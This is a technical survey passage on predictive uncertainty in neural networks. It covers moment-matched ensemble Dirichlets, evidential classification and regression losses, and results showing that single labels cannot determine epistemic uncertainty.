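If running the whole ensemble is affordable, the Dirichlet can come straight from its outputs. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, do this by matching moments. For each input they compute the mean $\hat\mu_k$ and variance $\hat\sigma_k^2$ of the members' probabilities for class $k$. Solving the formula for a Dirichlet's variance gives

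$$\hat\alpha_0^{(k)} = \frac{\hat\mu_k(1 - \hat\mu_k)}{\hat\sigma_k^2} - 1 .$$

Averaging this over the classes for which it is positive and finite, then multiplying the average by $\hat\mu_k$, gives each concentration. The method trains only the ordinary classifiers, so the loss cannot become unstable.

For the members (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), the variance is 0.02 and the precision is $0.21/0.02 - 1 = 9.5$, about half the proxy Dirichlet's 20. The precision is lower because Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki divide the squared deviations by $M - 1$ instead of $M$, which doubles the variance with two members. The table shows how the same pair of predictions splits under each description.

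| Description of the two members | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy decomposition of the members | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Proxy Dirichlet, before adding 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Moment-matched Dirichlet | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Credal intervals | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Moment matching can fail with very few members. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the variance is 0.32 and the formula gives a negative precision for both classes. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki used between 5 and 50 networks. They also tried refining the moment-matching estimate by maximum likelihood, which improved accuracy slightly for the smallest ensembles but often worsened the NLL.

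Their main application is deciding when a classifier should abstain. They trained 50 networks on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in seven classes, and set a threshold on the Dirichlet's total variance so that about 10% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. The ensemble accepted 70% of the test images and classified 89.9% of those correctly. Two evidential networks, which learn a Dirichlet directly from labels, accepted 56% and 63% and classified 91.4% and 91.3% of those correctly. The comparison favours the ensemble because it used 50 networks, where each evidential model used one, and was already more accurate before abstaining (79.7% against about 76%).

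Variance is also a questionable signal for abstaining, because it mostly measures disagreement among the networks. The total variance of a Dirichlet with mean $m$ and precision $\alpha_0$ is $(1 - \sum_k m_k^2)/(\alpha_0 + 1)$. If all the networks agree that an image has a 50% chance of belonging to each of two classes, and the precision is 1,000, the variance is 0.0005. An image with a 95% chance of belonging to one of the classes and a precision of 20 has a variance of 0.0045. The rule would reject the second image before the first, even though the prediction for the first is wrong half the time. Shen and colleagues use total uncertainty to find likely mistakes, since both noise and lack of knowledge can cause mistakes.

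## Evidential networks for classification

An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution for each input and learns it from ordinary labels rather than from an ensemble. One forward pass gives both an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. However, single labels determine only the mean of the Dirichlet, so its spread depends on the loss and the loss's settings.

### Concentrations as evidence

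*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces the softmax with a function whose outputs cannot be negative. Output $e_k$ is the evidence for class $k$, and the Dirichlet concentrations are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. If the evidence is zero for every class, the result is the flat Dirichlet, in which all probability vectors are equally plausible.

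This interpretation comes from subjective logic, a formal system for opinions that can include "I don't know". An opinion about $K$ classes gives each class a belief mass $b_k$ and leaves the rest as an uncertainty mass $u$, often called vacuity:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u + \sum_k b_k = 1 .$$

*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) proves that opinions and Dirichlet distributions correspond one to one. Suppose there are ten classes and the network finds 40 units of evidence for one of them and none for the others. The concentrations are 41 for that class and 1 for each of the other nine, which add up to 50. The belief in that class is $40/50 = 0.8$ and the vacuity is $10/50 = 0.2$. Sharing the vacuity equally among the classes adds 0.02 to each, so that class gets a probability of 0.82, the same as $\alpha_k/\alpha_0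 = 41/50$.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes four cases by whether one class dominates and whether the network is certain. The table gives a three-class example of each, with entropies in nats.

| Case | Concentrations | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, certain | (28, 1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
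| Dominant, uncertain | (3, 1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Balanced, certain | (10, 10, 10) | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Balanced, uncertain | (1, 1, 1) | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Vacuity depends only on the total concentration, which does not affect the predicted probabilities. An evidential loss therefore has to include something that sets the total.

### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, set the Dirichlet's total concentration by giving the network explicit targets. They separate distributional uncertainty, which arises when a test input is unlike the training data, from uncertainty about the network's weights. A prior network should output a sharp Dirichlet near one class for a clear input, a sharp Dirichlet in the middle of the simplex for an ambiguous input, and a flat Dirichlet for an unfamiliar input.

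Training needs two sets of inputs: ordinary labelled examples and out-of-distribution inputs, which need no labels. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\right) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\right).$$

In the version that Shen and colleagues analyse, the target $\hat\alpha$ for a labelled example has a concentration of $1 + \nu$ for the recorded class and 1 for every other class. The user chooses $\nu$, typically 100 or 1,000. Malinin and Gales also smooth the targets slightly, because very sharp ones make training difficult.

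This loss works poorly on noisy labels. If similar inputs are labeled "wolf" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, the network should output a sharp Dirichlet around (0.7, 0.3). Instead, the loss trains it toward two conflicting targets, one sharp peak near each class. The best-fitting Dirichlet spreads out to include both peaks, as it did for conflicting ensemble members. With $\nu = 100$, its concentrations are about 0.28 and 0.18, so the predicted probability of "wolf" is 61% instead of 70%. The total concentration is also lower than that of the flat Dirichlet for unfamiliar inputs.

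Malinin and Gales proposed a reverse-KL version in 2019, which swaps the two distributions inside each divergence. Conflicting labels then produce a single peak between the classes, because of a property of the Dirichlet derived below. Both versions still need out-of-distribution data, and the flat target only trains the network on the kinds of unfamiliar input included in that data.

### Losses without out-of-distribution data

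Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses that need only labelled examples. With $c$ for the recorded class, $m_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$ for the predicted probabilities, and $y_k$ equal to 1 for class $c$ and 0 otherwise, they are:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| NLL of the average prediction | $\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_c$ |
| Average NLL over the Dirichlet | $\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_c)$ |
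| Average squared error over the Dirichlet | $\sum_k (y_k - m_k)^2 + \sum_k \dfrac{m_k(1 - m_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}$ |

They chose the squared error because the other two losses produced excessive evidence and less stable results. The first sum in its formula measures how well the average prediction fits the label. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks towards zero as the total concentration grows, so more evidence always lowers the loss for a given average prediction.

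A penalty counteracts this by pulling the Dirichlet towards the flat one. Sensoy and colleagues reset the labelled class's concentration to 1, so that only evidence for the other classes is penalised, then add $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from this modified Dirichlet to the flat one. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. In the ten-class example with 40 units of evidence, the divergence is zero if the label is the main class and 13.4 nats otherwise.

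Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, also avoid out-of-distribution data. Their concern was that a network's direct outputs can take any value on inputs it has never seen. The network therefore turns an input into features $z$, estimates how densely the training examples of each class cluster around $z$, and sets

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples of class $k$. If the density falls to zero far from the data, the output becomes the flat Dirichlet automatically. The loss is the average NLL over the Dirichlet minus $\lambda$ times the Dirichlet's differential entropy, a measure of its spread. Belief matching, another method from 2020, uses the KL divergence from a chosen prior instead of the entropy. The two losses are the same when the prior is flat, apart from a constant.

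| Method | What the loss compares | Source of the concentrations | Out-of-distribution training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network (2018) | Forward KL to sharp and flat targets | Direct outputs | Needed |
| Prior network (2019) | Reverse KL to sharp and flat targets | Direct outputs | Needed |
| Evidential deep learning (2018) | Squared error plus KL penalty | Direct outputs | Not needed |
| Belief matching (2020) | Average NLL plus KL penalty | Direct outputs | Not needed |
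| Posterior network (2020) | Average NLL minus entropy | Class counts and densities | Not needed |

### The fixed target

Shen and colleagues show that several of these losses have the same ideal output. Take the average NLL over a second-order distribution $Q$, plus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from a Dirichlet prior with concentrations $\beta_k$. If the true class probabilities at an input are $p_k$, the expected loss is

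$$-\sum_k p_k\, \mathbb{E}_Q \log \pi_k + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log Q(\pi) - \log \mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \beta)\right].$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log Q(\pi) - \log\left(\mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \beta) \prod_k \pi_k^{\,p_k/\lambda}\right)\right].$$

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence from $Q$ to the distribution proportional to the expression in the inner brackets. The prior density is proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\beta_k - 1}$, so the product is proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\beta_k + p_k/\lambda - 1}$, which is again a Dirichlet. The expected loss is therefore lowest when

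$$\alpha_k = \beta_k + \frac{p_k}{\lambda} .$$

The reverse-KL prior network has the same ideal output on its labelled examples, with $\nu = 1/\lambda$. Its loss is linear in the target concentrations, so conflicting labels have the same effect as a single target equal to the average of their concentrations, $1 + \nu p_k$.

For true probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and a flat prior, the ideal outputs are:

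| λ | Concentrations | Predicted probabilities | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.7, 1.3) | (0.57, 0.43) | 0.545 | 0.140 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | (8, 4) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.597 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | (71, 31) | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.609 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| True values | – | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |

The network would output these values even with unlimited data and perfect training, so its epistemic uncertainty never reaches zero. Updating a flat prior on $n$ labels for this input, 70% of them "wolf", would give concentrations of $1 + 0.7n$ and $1 + 0.3n$. The fixed number $1/\lambda$ takes the place of $n$. Setting $\lambda = 0.01$ therefore amounts to assuming 100 labels for every input, whatever the size of the training set.

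The total concentration is the same for all inputs, $K + 1/\lambda$ with a flat prior. In the ideal case, vacuity is therefore no higher for a rare kind of training input than for a common one. Posterior networks start from a count of training examples, but their loss is lowest at the same fixed total.

The aleatoric estimate is more accurate because its error shrinks as $\lambda$ decreases. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the default in Shen and colleagues' experiments, it would be almost exact. However, its accuracy depends on the average prediction being accurate, as in an ordinary softmax classifier, so it would be vulnerable to the same overconfidence. If the network memorises a single label for the ambiguous input, it behaves as if the true probabilities were (1, 0). With $\lambda = 0.01$, the concentrations become (101, 1) and the aleatoric estimate drops from 0.609 to 0.05 nats.

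Experiments on real images agreed with the theorem. As the training set grew, accuracy improved but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with $\lambda$, although the noise in the labels had not changed.

Shen and colleagues extend the theorem to squared error, for which the target is also fixed but is no longer a Dirichlet. Their loss penalises evidence for every class, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempt the recorded class. The exemption doesn't remove the problem. For true probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and $\lambda = 1$, the expected value of the original loss is lowest at concentrations of about 1.85 and 1, so the vacuity stays at 0.70 however much data there is.

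### Why single outcomes cannot reward honest uncertainty

The fixed target raises the question of whether a better loss exists. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets two requirements for a loss that compares a second-order distribution with observed labels. First, the uncertainty of the best-fitting distribution should fall, on average, as the number of labels grows. Second, with unlimited labels, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true probabilities.

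Losses without a penalty fail the first requirement. Log loss and squared error are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over a second-order distribution is never lower than the loss of its average prediction. After one head and one tail, a learner therefore minimizes its loss by putting all its probability on the coin being fair, just as it would after a million heads and a million tails.

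Bengs and colleagues argued that when the loss includes a penalty, a large $\lambda$ violates the second requirement and a small $\lambda$ violates the first. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which take the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0 when it is $-\infty$. With the correct value, a point mass incurs an infinite penalty for any positive $\lambda$, so it cannot be optimal even when $\lambda$ is small, and the claim about small values no longer holds. The claim about large values becomes stronger, since the fixed target violates the second requirement for every positive $\lambda$.

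Bengs and colleagues also simulated coin flips with a squared-error loss and various values of $\lambda$. They divided the possible probabilities of heads into 1,000 bins, so the entropy was 0 bits for a point mass and 9.97 bits for a flat distribution. With $\lambda = 1$ and a fair coin, the entropy fell from 9.6 bits after ten flips to 3.2 bits after 100,000. It depended almost entirely on the number of flips divided by $\lambda$: it was about 4.9 bits for 1,000 flips with $\lambda = 0.1$, for 10,000 with $\lambda = 1$ and for 100,000 with $\lambda = 10$. One would expect this pattern from a single penalty on the whole dataset. Evidential training applies the penalty to every example, so more data does not make it relatively weaker, and the fall in entropy need not conflict with a fixed target.

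The simulations show how much the network's uncertainty depends on $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues note that one could lower $\lambda$ as the dataset grows, but the user would still be setting the network's uncertainty through the choice of $\lambda$.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the question to any loss on single outcomes. Suppose a learner's honest belief is the second-order distribution $Q$, and it reports $\hat Q$. By its own belief, it expects the loss

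$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim Q} \sum_k \pi_k\, L(\hat Q, k) = \sum_k \bar\pi_k\, L(\hat Q, k),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average of $Q$. The belief affects the expected loss only through this average. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows only that it has two heads or two tails, with equal chances, both have an average of (0.5, 0.5). They expect the same loss from every possible report, so whatever report is best for one is also best for the other. No loss can make honesty the unique best policy for both.

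Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem, under which no loss in two broad families guarantees that an honest report is among the minimisers. One family contains continuous losses that fall whenever the average probability of the observed label rises. That part of the theorem seems too strong, because in binary classification the squared error of the average prediction belongs to this family and an honest report minimises it, as does every other report with the same average. The weaker result is enough to rule out learning the spread from single labels.

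Both results apply only to losses that use one outcome at a time. Shen and colleagues point out that the argument does not apply to distillation, which compares the student with a whole distribution of teacher predictions. It also does not apply to training on pairs of independent labels, which can distinguish these two coins.

### Comparison with retrained networks

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution for judging whether an epistemic uncertainty estimate is wrong. The reference for a given input is the spread of predictions that ordinary networks would make if each were trained on a different training set of the same size from the same source. Jürgens and colleagues do not treat this spread as the only correct measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the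 architecture, the loss and the optimiser. An evidential network with the same design should still come close to it.

For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the reference is the distribution of the observed share of heads after $n$ flips. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.21/n}$, which is 0.046 for 100 flips and 0.0046 for 10,000. The ideal evidential output with $\lambda = 0.01$ has a standard deviation of 0.045 in both cases, which is close to the reference at 100 flips but about ten times too wide at 10,000.

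Jürgens and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic problem with two classes, where the probability of the positive class was $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5 and the test inputs between 0 and 1, so half of the test range contained no training data. They trained 100 ordinary networks on separate samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 points, and compared the spread of their predictions with the outputs of evidential networks of the same design.

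The results depended on the type of loss:

- The average loss over the second-order distribution, without a penalty, gave an almost single-point distribution at every sample size. The concentrations were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.
- Adding an entropy penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data.
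- The loss of the average prediction gave very different spreads in repeated runs on the same data. Many Dirichlets have the same average, so this loss doesn't determine which one the network learns. A penalty reduced the variation.

Varying $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 did not remove the gap from the reference, even on inputs similar to the training data. Jürgens and colleagues compare the penalty to a budget because it fixes the total epistemic uncertainty the network outputs over the training examples, regardless of how much is justified.

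### What evidential networks are good for

Many applications only need to rank inputs by uncertainty. For example, a medical system might send the most uncertain tenth of its scans to a doctor, and multiplying every uncertainty by five would not change which scans it sends. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential networks perform well in practice even though the absolute values of their uncertainty estimates are arbitrary.

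Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of a handwritten digit 1. An ordinary network classifies it with high confidence as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rises sharply after about 50 degrees. Evidential networks can also identify likely mistakes with only one forward pass, as they did in Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's test on skin images.

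Shen and colleagues explain evidential networks' performance on unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with energy-based detectors. An energy-based detector is an ordinary classifier that is also trained to make the sum of its exponentiated logits large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. The energy is minus the logarithm of this sum. In an evidential network, the total concentration $\alpha_0$ plays the same role as the sum, with a target of about $1/\lambda$ for training inputs and $K$ for out-of-distribution inputs, if any are used.

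This interpretation explains two other results. On CIFAR-10, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 consistently improved the detection of unfamiliar images, as expected if detection depends on the gap between the two targets. On synthetic data, replacing the reverse-KL loss with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the concentrations produced similar uncertainty maps. The Dirichlet theory therefore contributes less to detection than the original papers suggest.

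However, a large total on the training data does not guarantee a small one elsewhere. In the synthetic tests, belief matching, which uses neither out-of-distribution data nor a density model, could not distinguish the training region from the empty space around it. Adding either one to solve this problem gave no clear advantage on real images. Shen and colleagues found that training on out-of-distribution data was sensitive to the choice of architecture, and that density models could fail even with a moderate number of features.

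None of this supports treating the separate uncertainties as quantities. Settings can vary widely in practice. For example, the evidential networks in the software library *probly* (2026) use squared error with a final penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. The two networks' vacuity values are therefore not comparable, even apart from the different numbers of classes.

Some researchers use the method with this limitation in mind. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of ranked results from users' clicks, describes evidential learning as a heuristic that gives a useful proxy for uncertainty. The paper combines an entropy penalty with early stopping to keep the distributions from collapsing to single points, so the reported uncertainty depends partly on when training stops.

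### Repairs to training and to the Dirichlet

Some repairs address a separate problem, which is that evidential networks can fail to learn from certain examples. If the evidence for class $k$ is $e_k = \max(0, z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the raw output for that class, the derivative of $e_k$ is zero whenever $z_k$ is negative. An example whose raw outputs are all negative therefore has no evidence for any class and produces no gradient to increase it. The network can't learn from that example unless updates from other examples raise at least one of these outputs above zero.

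*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls this the zero-evidence region. Setting $e_k = e^{z_k}$ shrinks the region but does not fully solve the problem. With ten classes and all raw outputs at −5, the NLL of the average prediction has a derivative of only −0.006 with respect to the correct class's output, compared with −0.9 for an ordinary softmax classifier. The paper therefore adds a term that rewards evidence for the correct class, so that every example contributes to training.

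The exponential function performed best in the paper's experiments, and the extra term further improved test accuracy. The modified networks also remained stable under a strong penalty on evidence for wrong classes, while the unmodified networks deteriorated. These changes make evidential networks better classifiers, but the size of the reported uncertainty still depends on the loss weights.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) questions the Dirichlet itself, because its mean and total concentration fix all of its variances and covariances. Suppose two ensemble members output (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1) for wolf, dog and fox. They disagree about wolf and dog but agree about fox. A Dirichlet with the same mean must also assign some variance to fox, so it can't represent a disagreement that involves only two of the classes.

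*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists several recent variants. A flexible Dirichlet from 2025 can take more shapes, and a method from 2023 adds a Dirichlet output to an already trained classifier. Neither change gives the loss the information about the spread that single labels lack, because the impossibility argument holds for second-order distributions of any shape.

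*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) uses possibility theory as its foundation instead. This theory grades how plausible each candidate is, and the grades, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1. The method derives a possibilistic version of a posterior over predictions and trains a network to output a Dirichlet that approximates it. The training target follows from a stated rule for updating beliefs, but it still depends on the assumptions behind that rule because the data contain only one label per example.

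Shen and colleagues' own remedy, bootstrap distillation, restores uncertainty about the model. Prediction still takes one pass, but training requires more compute, which removes the advantage that made evidential networks attractive.

### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test instead of a new loss. For two classes, a model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the positive class occurs as often as that distribution's average predicts. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs only by their average prediction, because it also separates inputs with the same average but different spreads. For example, if a network predicts 70% for two groups of scans, one with high epistemic uncertainty and one with low, the positive class must occur in 70% of each group, not just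 70% of all the scans.

Hoarau also expresses the condition in terms of variance. Let a group's second-order distribution have average $m$ and variance $V$, and let the positive class occur with frequency $r$. If $\theta$ is a probability drawn from the distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}(\theta - r)^2 = V + (m - r)^2 .$$

The model is epistemically calibrated if the left side equals $V$ for every group. Hoarau's error measure sorts inputs into groups with similar predictions and averages the absolute difference between the left side and $V$. In tests on CIFAR-10, which Hoarau split into ten yes-or-no tasks, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well and random forests did worst. The tests did not include evidential networks.

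The test checks the average within each group but not the size of the spread, because the two sides of the formula differ by $(m - r)^2$, which does not contain $V$. If half the scans in a group are positive, a network passes whether it outputs concentrations of (1, 1) or (1000, 1000) for every scan. Multiplying all of an evidential network's concentrations by 100 would not change its result, so the test cannot detect a badly chosen $\lambda$ if the average predictions are right. Checking the spread requires several independent labels per input, as in the higher-order calibration of Ahdritz and colleagues.

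## Evidential networks for regression

An evidential network for regression outputs a second-order distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and learns it from single measured outcomes. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version. One forward pass gives a prediction, an aleatoric variance and an epistemic variance. However, the likelihood determines only the sum of the two variances, so the split between them depends on a penalty and on how training proceeds.

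### Four outputs and a penalty

The method assumes that the outcomes at each input follow a Gaussian with an unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about both:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right).$$

The network outputs the four numbers $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\nu$ and $\beta$ positive and $\alpha$ above 1. The predicted mean is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties are

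$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

This is the Normal-Wishart distribution of regression prior networks, written in different symbols. Those networks learn it from the predictions of an ensemble, whereas evidential networks learn it from only one label per input. Amini and colleagues interpret $\nu$ and $\alpha$ as counts of imaginary observations that support the mean and the variance. The distribution is the conjugate prior for a Gaussian, so updating it on Gaussian data gives another distribution of the same form. Conjugacy keeps the formulas simple but ties the uncertainty about the mean to the noise variance.

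Averaging the Gaussian over this distribution gives a Student-t centred on $\gamma$, with $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom and a squared scale of $\beta(1 + \nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. Writing $c = \beta(1 + 1/\nu)$, its NLL is

$$L = \tfrac12 \log(2\pi c) + \left(\alpha + \tfrac12\right)\log\left(1 + \frac{(y - \gamma)^2}{2c}\right) + \log\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha + \frac12)} .$$

The method assumes Gaussian noise, so the heavy tails represent uncertainty about $\sigma^2$. If the real noise has heavy tails, the network fits them with a low $\alpha$, which a user would misread as a lack of evidence.

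Evidential classifiers include a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet towards a flat one. The same approach fails here because the KL divergence to a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Amini and colleagues instead add the evidence penalty

$$\lambda\,|y - \gamma|\,(2\nu + \alpha),$$

which makes evidence costly where the prediction is wrong. They report overconfident estimates at $\lambda = 0$ and inflated ones when $\lambda$ is too high.

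In their main experiment, they trained networks to estimate depth from more than 27,000 indoor photographs. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for Monte Carlo dropout. All three methods separated indoor scenes from outdoor driving scenes almost perfectly. On nine small tabular datasets, the evidential network had the lowest average NLL on seven and came within 0.02 of the best on the other two. It made predictions in about a quarter of the time taken by an ensemble of five networks.

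### The same likelihood with different splits

The NLL depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $c$. With $\alpha = 2$, all the settings in this table give $c = 2$ and therefore exactly the same Student-t:

| β | ν | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Evidence, 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 1/9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The total variance is always $c/(\alpha - 1) = 2$. The likelihood cannot distinguish between these settings, however much data there is, so a good NLL on test data is no evidence that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is right. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) calls this an inherent identifiability issue. It is an example of the general obstacle for second-order losses on single outcomes.

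Only the penalty differs between the settings, and it is always smaller for a smaller $\nu$. For an error of 1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.022 at $\nu = 1/9$, 0.04 at $\nu = 1$ and 0.08 at $\nu = 3$. If $\nu$ shrinks towards zero while $c$ and $\alpha$ stay fixed, the aleatoric estimate also falls to zero and the epistemic estimate accounts for the whole variance. The loss therefore pushes the aleatoric estimate towards zero, however noisy the labels are and however many examples there are. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also warns that the learned epistemic part may not vanish with infinite data.

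### Convergence speed as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, investigated why the method still often gives plausible results. They repeated one of the original tests, training 50 small networks on 1,000 points from the curve $y = x^3$, with $x$ between −4 and 4 and a constant noise standard deviation of 3. As in the original paper, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was large outside the training range. But the estimated aleatoric standard deviation peaked at only about 0.7.

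The width of the Student-t, $w = \sqrt{c/\alpha}$, was close to 3, which shows that the networks had learned the noise. But almost all of it appeared in their estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The values of $\alpha$ settled near 2, which makes the total variance about 18. The aleatoric variance was $0.7^2$, less than 3% of that total.

Meinert and colleagues explain the plausible pattern by the order in which training proceeds:

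1. Early in training, the errors are large at inputs where the mean is slow to fit. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $\nu$ is $2\lambda|y - \gamma|$, so $\nu$ falls fastest at these inputs.
2. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also affect the width of the Student-t, and their changes interrupt the fall of $\nu$.
3. Once the width is right, $\nu$ can fall further only if $\beta$ changes with it. By then the errors are small, so this happens slowly.

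The final $\nu$ mostly reflects how quickly the mean converged at each input. This can produce a sensible ranking, because inputs with more data nearby receive more updates in each pass. But the values depend on the learning rate, the starting weights and the length of training, so Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative changes are meaningful. The ranking also requires $\nu$ to converge slowly. When they added a penalty of $\lambda|y - \gamma|\nu$ to other likelihoods, $\nu$ quickly dropped to almost exactly zero, even with a very small $\lambda$.

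### The alternatives of Meinert and colleagues

Meinert and colleagues propose $w$ as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the table above, $w$ is 1 for every setting, so the aleatoric measure no longer depends on the arbitrary split. The epistemic measure still depends on it, with values of 1, 0.58 and 3.

They also divide the error in the penalty by $w$. Otherwise, noisy inputs lose evidence merely because their errors are larger. A simpler version replaces the Student-t with a Gaussian of variance $v = \beta/\nu$ and uses the loss

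$$L = \log v + (1 + \lambda\nu)\frac{(y - \gamma)^2}{v} .$$

They tested this version on a flat line with one narrow pulse in the middle. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the centre and 0.1 to the right. Under the original loss, the higher noise on the right also raised the epistemic estimate. The new loss gave a roughly symmetric epistemic estimate around the pulse and a better aleatoric estimate. In the test on $y = x^3$, however, its results varied much more between runs than those of the original loss.

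The new loss does not determine $\nu$ either. For a fixed $\nu$, the $v$ that minimizes the loss is $1 + \lambda\nu$ times the expected squared error. Substituting this value leaves a term $\log(1 + \lambda\nu)$, which is again lowest at $\nu = 0$. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fix the underlying problem.

In their repeat of the depth experiment, the epistemic standard deviation was almost the same as $w$. The formulas imply this when $\nu$ is small, because the epistemic variance is then close to $c/(\alpha - 1)$ and $w^2$ is $c/\alpha$. They also trained a Gaussian variance head on the same task. After 26,000 updates its standard deviation was well calibrated. After 45,000 it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor from outdoor images. Since a variance head has no separate output for epistemic uncertainty, good results on this benchmark, including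 the original ones, are weak evidence that a network has learned it.

### Repairs to the gradients and the penalty

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, address a different failure. Networks usually compute $\alpha = 1 + \log(1 + e^{o})$ from a raw output $o$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, both reported variances are very large, and the derivative of $\alpha$ with respect to $o$ is almost zero (0.007 at $o = -5$). Training then barely changes $\alpha$, much as evidential classifiers stop learning in the zero-evidence region.

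Ye and colleagues add the term

$$-\lambda_1\,|y - \gamma|\,\log\left(e^{\alpha - 1} - 1\right).$$

The logarithm equals $o$, so the derivative with respect to $o$ is $-\lambda_1|y - \gamma|$, which is nonzero whenever there is an error. On the indoor depth images, when the networks started in the problem region, the calibration error was 0.226 with the original loss and 0.024 with the extra term. From an ordinary start, the errors were 0.137 and 0.029. The error of 0.137 is about four times the figure that Amini and colleagues reported for the same method and dataset, which suggests that calibration depends heavily on training details.

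The extra term rewards a larger $\alpha$ wherever there is an error, while the original penalty discourages it. If $\lambda_1$ is at least as large as $\lambda$, the two terms together always push $\alpha$ upwards. This prevents training from stalling but does not determine the split, because the likelihood still depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $c$.

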